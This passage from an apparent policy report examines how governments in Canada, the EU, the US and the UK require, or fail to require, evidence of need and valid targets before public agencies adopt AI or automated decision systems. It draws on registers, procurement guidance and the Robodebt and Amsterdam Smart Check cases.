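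More importantly, the participants had to use AI, so a problem that AI couldn't solve counted as a failed idea. An office that can also shorten a form or hire another caseworker could still solve such a problem. Yildirim and colleagues' second stage therefore shows a weakness of starting from needs after choosing the technology, and need-first scoping would avoid that weakness.

Starting only from capabilities can fail too. In *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025) began by picking tasks that they assumed pre-trained models could do, including scanning résumés, classifying messages and giving feedback on posters. All of their prototypes failed for technical, ethical or user-acceptance reasons, and the researchers found that the tools made more work for people. Models have improved much since then, so some of the technical failures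 would probably not recur, but people might still not want the tools. The researchers then turned to studying 85 applications that other researchers had built for identifiable users.

A list of capabilities is still useful to a need-first team. Park and colleagues note that 25 of the 40 features in the earlier collection needed only moderate accuracy to be valuable, so a team that assumes it needs a nearly perfect model may overlook simple solutions. The team just has to write down the need before using the list, and keep an option without AI in the comparison. Jung and colleagues suggest judging ideas side by side for technical, financial, ethical and user-acceptance risks. The professionals who tried their method were open to this and could agree on a choice, but said they did not often brainstorm new products at work.

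Keeping the need fixed while everything else changes answers much of the objection. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a team holds R constant and revises D and S as it learns more. It can build an early model to find out what is feasible, as the two organisations that developed the product and model in parallel did, without changing the project's purpose to fit the result. The benefits office needed a requirement clear enough to test both tax records and reviewers' decisions as targets, but it didn't have to know at the start that tax records were better.

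R sometimes has to change, and REAL allows this. The car's designers, for example, reasonably had to specify the visibility in which they could guarantee it would stop. But the same freedom lets a team make a bad system pass by weakening R. One safeguard is to let only the people who have the need approve a change, and to require a reason other than a poor test score. If families told the office that steady payments mattered more to them than receiving every pound within a month, the office should rewrite the requirement and test the options again. If the data team wanted to replace "underpaid" with "altered by a reviewer" because a model predicts the latter better, the families would have no reason to agree.

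Iterating around a fixed need is less effective at finding needs that nobody has mentioned. The Copilot user with a hearing disability benefited from meeting records, but the department's trial had not set out to examine that benefit. A team that finds a benefit like this can record the new need, with its own alternatives and test, instead of counting the benefit as a success for the original project.

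## Laws and purchasing rules that ask for the need first

A team under pressure to automate will probably not check its target or consider options without AI unless someone makes it. Several governments now have rules that could make teams take these steps, but some require more than others.

The demands are of four kinds:

- a stated purpose, such as "find overpaid claims";
- evidence of the need and of the alternatives considered, including whose need it is and how the office knows about it;
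- proof that the target is valid, such as a comparison with hand-checked cases;
- a gate, meaning a point at which the project cannot go on until someone with authority has approved stated evidence.

The hypothetical benefits office could state a purpose for its overpayment model in one sentence. Evidence of need would be harder to produce, because anyone looking for it would find the 300 families who never applied. An approval gate adds no evidence, so its value depends on what the approver sees and whether they are willing to refuse.

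The table shows when the main rules apply and who can refuse a project under them.

| Rule | When it applies | Who can refuse | What refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | During design and again before launch | The department's top official or a committee of ministers, but only for higher-risk systems | The system cannot launch |
| EU: AI Act | Before a high-risk system is sold or used | Usually nobody in advance; regulators can act later | A regulator can restrict or withdraw the system |
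| US: memorandum M-25-21 | Before a high-impact system is deployed | The agency official who accepts the risk | The agency cannot deploy the system |
| US: memorandum M-25-22 | During a purchase | Nobody new | – |
| UK: Service Standard | At the end of each development phase | A panel of assessors | The team must fix the problems before moving on |

### Canada scores the risk of automating

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision. This includes systems of hand-written rules, which American and European AI regulation mostly leaves out. The Directive took effect in April 2019, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for organisations that must follow several sets of Canadian rules.

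Before launch, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that Public Services and Procurement Canada filled in for its pay assistant. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They must consult their lawyers earlier, at the concept stage. A significant change to a system also calls for an updated assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Such a rule would have been useful in Arkansas, where the state began setting people's home care hours with a tool it had used to decide who was eligible.

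The Government of Canada later added questions to the assessment about why a department wants to automate. It proposed them in its *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* and announced the resulting changes to the Directive in its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments must now give their reasons and state whether they considered a process without automation. But the assessment's main result is a risk level from I to IV, and a department that considered no alternatives can still go ahead.

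These reasons count for little in the score. The ten questions about the project, which also cover risk and legal authority, are together worth at most 22 of the 169 risk points. A project that got all 22 and no others would score 13 per cent, well within Level I. Under the guidance, staff who don't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that has not investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that has investigated and found it.

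The level determines who has to approve the system. Under the version of the Directive that followed the April 2023 amendments, Levels I and II need no special approval. Level III needs approval from the deputy head, the department's top official, and Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Suppose a project scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 60 of the 75 points for reducing risks, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. This leaves 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, so the project falls to Level II and the deputy head no longer has to approve it. Consultation is worth only 10 of those 75 points, so a department could score nothing for it and still qualify for the deduction.

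The Directive comes closest to requiring validity in its rule that departments check that their data are relevant, accurate and up to date. Rotterdam's investigation records might have passed this check, since they accurately showed what investigators had decided. Departments must also publish information on how well a system meets its programme's objectives. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require them to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides, and use these to correct the system. That could reveal a bad target after launch, although families who never applied would have no decision to complain about.

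### Europe's rules start with the supplier's purpose

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is usually whoever develops the system, so this purpose may leave out what the buyer or the public needs. For example, "ranks benefit claims by their likelihood of error" would meet the definition.

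Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits count as high-risk. Before a public body first uses one, it must carry out a fundamental-rights assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if things go wrong. The body must then notify the regulator of the results, but it does not need the regulator to approve them. The Act's list of what the assessment must contain does not include a comparison with other ways to meet the need.

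The Act goes further than the Canadian Directive on validity. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. A provider that wrote "we assume that altered awards represent underpayments" would at least give a buyer an assumption to check. But documenting an assumption is much easier than testing it, and providers of benefits systems generally assess their own compliance.

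None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that explain how to comply.

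### The United States has a duty to stop, with exceptions

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, has the strictest consequence of these rules. Agencies must stop using any high-impact AI system that doesn't follow the memo's minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it detects benefit fraud or decides who continues to receive a benefit.

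Before deploying such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process;
- whether the data suit that purpose;
- the possible effects of using AI and of not using it;
- the costs and any expected savings.

The requirement to compare a system with the existing process does call for evidence about an alternative, but only that one. Amsterdam could have met it by comparing Smart Check with its caseworkers, which it did. The city would not have had to consider extra staff, simpler paperwork or a search for people who had never applied.

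M-25-21 requires agencies to keep their assessments up to date using "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". This could mean that a target must be valid, or only that it should help to predict something that happens later, and OMB sets no test for it. A model that predicts which claims investigators will penalise would meet the second reading, because a penalty is a real-world outcome.

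The agency itself decides whether a project goes ahead. Someone who did not work on the system reviews the assessment and comments on it but cannot veto the project, and the official who accepts the risk signs the assessment. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the minimum practices if following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), these officers are now meant to be "change agents and AI advocates". That role fits poorly with deciding when to relax the safeguards, though an advocate for AI can still refuse a bad project.

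Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. This makes sense because an agency may need a pilot to produce the evidence for an assessment. But it also means the agency doesn't have to provide all the evidence until after it has chosen a technology, paid for it and assigned staff to it.

The companion memorandum on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025. Agencies must bring together people with different expertise and judge early whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. OMB also encourages them to test products in realistic conditions and to write requirements in terms of performance. The first stage, "identification of requirements", starts when an agency is already planning to buy AI, and the memorandum does not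 focus on whether the agency needs it.

### Britain has the earliest question about need

The UK government's Service Standard comes closest to need-first scoping, perhaps because it is not about AI. Its first point is to understand users and their needs, and teams are supposed to study the problem before they settle on a solution. Panels assess many central government services at the end of each development phase, so they can send a team back for not understanding its users before it has built much software to defend.

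The Standard's weakness is the word "users". The users of an internal assistant are civil servants, so a team could research caseworkers' needs very well and still learn nothing about claimants.

The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) adds guidance specific to AI. One of its ten principles is to use the right tool for the job, which includes accepting that AI is sometimes the wrong one, but the *Playbook* does not add an approval step of its own. Central government departments also publish transparency records for algorithmic tools that affect the public. The template has a field for the alternatives considered, so readers can see whether a department claims to have compared other options. However, the tool is normally in use or on trial by the time the record is published.

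New Zealand puts the same question more directly. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment questionnaire* has officials explain how the algorithm is better than the status quo and whether it is the best solution for the issue. The same item has them explain why they selected the algorithm, so they are defending a choice they have already made.

### What agencies write in public registers

Algorithm registers are public lists of the automated systems that a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in 2020, and many national governments have followed. Registers are the best source of evidence on how agencies respond when asked to state a system's purpose, because researchers can read thousands of answers to the same questions.

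Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use and aimed at efficiency. Common justifications were reducing workload and managing backlogs. Staff may really need this help, and clearing a backlog can help the people in it. But the fields that the researchers list cover a system's users, capabilities, data and results, and none covers the need for the system or the alternatives to it. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify their data. The register includes many systems outside the Directive, so these gaps don't show that departments broke the Directive's rules.

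The American inventories are more revealing because agencies have to update them. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), Das, Vashistha and colleagues matched entries from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases to see how descriptions of the same system changed. The inventory grew from 710 to 3,611 entries over this period. Agencies mostly justified AI by savings in time, cost or workload, or by better accuracy and consistency, and few mentioned fairness. In one entry, the Justice Department wrote "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints", describing a staff shortage and a tool but not whether people who complain get better answers.

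The researchers also followed 272 systems that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. The categories changed in 2025, and this is what happened to them:

| Category in 2025 | Systems | Did the agency have to explain? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No, but it had to answer the questions about safeguards |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No, and 18 gave no reason |

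The questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals therefore did not apply to about one in six. Some of these changes were probably correct. In the other direction, 143 of 1,045 matched systems that had been in neither old category moved into one of the first two rows of the table.

The written explanations are harder to defend. Agencies gave 109 explanations for systems they presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be, using only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its systems in this group, and that sentence only restated the definition of high-impact AI. The department could have looked carefully at each system and reached the same conclusion every time, but a reader can't tell whether it did.

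Agencies left the question about potential harm blank in 45 per cent of their entries for high-impact systems in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of these 102 blanks, so the overall rate reflects that department more than federal agencies in general. In an earlier audit cited by Das and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office found a wider problem, with incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed.

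Agencies have to explain ready-made assistants least, although these products have the clearest technology-first start. In 2025 agencies reported common commercial AI tools in a separate file, where they only had to say whether they used such tools for each of 20 tasks. Of the 45 agencies in the file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot. The file did not cover what data they gave Copilot or who checked the results.

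### What happened at the American deadline

The duty to stop using non-compliant systems took effect on 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around that date and checked their updated inventories.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing fields for 90 high-impact systems and moved four others back to development or retired them, although a completed field doesn't show that anyone did the work well.

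Other agencies complied by reclassifying systems as no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories. The Department of Energy's decision may have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updates. Several of these departments run systems with serious consequences for individuals, including a Homeland Security app that identifies people from photographs.

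FedScoop found that very few agencies were using waivers; the Department of Energy was one that did. Agencies had little need for waivers while they could reclassify a system instead. An earlier FedScoop review of compliance plans found that agencies differed in how carefully they decided what counted as high-impact.

Agencies therefore did more in response to a requirement with a deadline and a penalty than to a field in a form. But the requirement enforced risk practices, and an agency could complete all of them for a fraud model that predicted the wrong thing, provided it documented the model's purpose, trained the operators and offered appeals.

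### Publishing a problem instead of a product

An ordinary tender describes what the buyer wants to buy, while in problem-based procurement the buyer publishes a problem and lets suppliers propose solutions. The World Economic Forum recommends this approach in *AI Procurement in a Box*, a set of guidelines for governments. Shen and colleagues quote its advice to focus on stating the problem clearly and leave the details of the solution until later. The Forum adds that buyers who do this may discover a more important problem or find that the original one was only a symptom.

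The benefits office might publish this: "About 300 families in our district qualify for the rent supplement but have not applied. We want them to receive it within a month." One company could offer a model that predicts who qualifies, and another could offer a partly completed form and a mailing service. An ordinary tender for "a machine-learning system to identify eligible households" would have excluded the second company before anyone compared the two offers.

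This approach has at least two problems. First, the companies that answer a call for AI solutions mostly sell AI, so the buyer may have already chosen the technology by where it advertises. Second, someone still has to turn the problem into a target. Shen and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that never manages to turn at a busy junction because its makers defined safe driving as always giving way. If suppliers choose the target, they have a reason to choose one on which their product does well. The office could protect itself by withholding a hand-checked sample from suppliers and scoring every proposal on it, including those without AI.

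Paying by results doesn't remove the difficulty. If the office pays for each family newly receiving the supplement, a supplier will do best by finding the families who are easiest to reach and ignoring those who need an interpreter or have no fixed address.

The evidence that problem-based procurement works is thin. Shen and colleagues report that more than 200 people from government, universities and industry took part in the initiative behind the guidelines, and that pilots in the UK and Brazil validated them. A pilot can show that officials can follow the guidelines, but showing that the guidelines lead to fewer proxy goals would require comparing the systems those officials bought with similar systems bought in the ordinary way, and judging both against the original need.

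### An instrument for checking whether the institution is ready

Even a project with a real need and a good model can fail because the organisation can't use it. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose an instrument called Institutional Alignment Readiness to find this out before deployment. It covers five conditions:

- institutional and operational compatibility, such as a clear route to approval and a fit with how staff work;
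- data ecosystem maturity, such as access to data that represent the people concerned;
- human oversight capacity, including qualified people to act on the results;
- fiscal sustainability, meaning money for maintenance after the pilot;
- regulatory alignment readiness, such as a legal basis for collecting and sharing the data.

The result is a stage instead of a score. A system may be not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for wider use. The stages have no fixed thresholds, because a missing legal basis should stop a project while a shortage of trained staff might only limit its size.

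The instrument comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs to help find those who needed a referral, and the other looked for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. The photograph project collected data and built an early model within two months. Getting permission and access at more schools then took more than six months. The speech project started with a different idea and changed direction because the data for that idea did not exist.

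Nobody has yet tested the instrument on other projects. Legara and colleagues derived the five conditions from these two cases, so the cases aren't independent evidence that the conditions predict success. They say that the instrument is not validated and that other teams need to try it in other sectors and countries. They still claim that each condition is independently necessary, which two stalled projects are too few to establish.

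The instrument also does not assess need. Both school projects began with problems that stakeholders had defined, so the researchers could take the need for granted. In a technology-first project, this omission would be a serious gap. Amsterdam had money, investigators, legal advice and a route to approval for Smart Check, so it might have done well on all five conditions even though claimants' representatives did not want the model.

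### Robodebt and Smart Check under the four demands

The table applies each demand to the Australian debt scheme and the Amsterdam fraud model, on the assumption that officials answered honestly.

| Demand | Robodebt | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | No effect. "Recover overpayments" is a clear purpose. | No effect. The city had already written down four aims. |
| Evidence of need and alternatives | Might have changed it. Officials would have had to compare averaging with asking for payslips, but averaging would have looked much cheaper. | Would probably have changed it. Claimants' representatives wanted other problems solved, and the city had not compared remedies for them. |
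| Proof of a valid target | Would have stopped it. Checking a few hundred averaged debts against payslips would have revealed many false ones. | Would have changed it. A random sample of applications would have shown how poorly past investigations represented live cases. |
| A gate | Had one, and passed. Ministers approved a proposal that hid the use of averaging. | Had one at the end of the pilot, and failed. An earlier gate might have saved much of the money. |

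For Robodebt, proof of validity is the most effective requirement because officials have to look at actual cases to provide it. An official can leave a lawyer's warning out of a Cabinet paper, but it is harder to produce a sample of correct debts when the method generates wrong ones. Proof of validity is less decisive for Smart Check, whose label was "worthy of investigation". Experts checking a random sample might have confirmed that the model found such applications, but this would not have shown whether the city should be looking for them. Evidence of need would have been more useful there, especially if the city had gathered it before 2019 instead of two years into the design.

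The existing laws would have applied these demands unevenly. Neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act would have covered Robodebt's formula, because M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. Canada's Directive would have covered it, but the requirement to consult lawyers early would have added little, since Australian officials already had legal advice in 2014.

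Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the European rules and high-impact under the American ones. But its live trial might have qualified for the American exemption for pilot programs, and Amsterdam's precautions went beyond much of what either set of rules requires.

### Cost, box-ticking and needs written to fit

Evidence of need costs money, and most projects that have to provide it will turn out to be harmless. In the invented office, one person took about three months to review 470 households. Smart Check cost the city about €500,000, so if each review costs €20,000, the reviews pay for themselves when they prevent one failure of that scale in every 25 projects. Nobody knows whether they would prevent that many. The calculation also leaves out the harm to claimants, which favours the review, and the delay to useful projects, which counts against it. It seems sensible to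 require a review only where a system can take away someone's income or care, though the American experience suggests that agencies will then argue about which systems those are.

The objection that forms encourage box-ticking is largely right about forms that require written explanations, because a department can copy one sentence 32 times. A result such as "we checked 140 claims by hand, found 20 underpaid, and the proposed target identified 17 of them" is harder to copy, because each system needs its own numbers and an auditor can ask to see the cases. An office could answer all 106 questions on Canada's questionnaire without examining any households. A rule could instead require fewer explanations and more observations, which would also shorten the form.

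A rule that asks for the need first cannot easily stop people from writing a need to fit a tool they have already chosen. Banning the name of the technology doesn't help much. "Staff need to summarise long reports faster" mentions no product, but it describes what an AI assistant does so closely that nothing else is likely to win the contract. A better check is to ask what staff would do with the summaries and who would notice if the summaries stopped. The answer may be that managers need to decide cases sooner, and shorter or fewer reports could also meet that need.

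When a need is written down, and who has a say in it, matter more than how it is worded. An office is less likely to fit the need to a product if it writes the need down before talking to suppliers, and if the people who have the need can object. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) helps government staff consult the people a system would affect before adopting it, and covers local needs and alternative solutions as well as risks. But staff choose whether to use it, and those who have already picked a product have the least reason to. A finance ministry could change that by releasing a small budget to establish the need, and withholding the rest until someone outside the project has seen the evidence and at least one costed option without AI.
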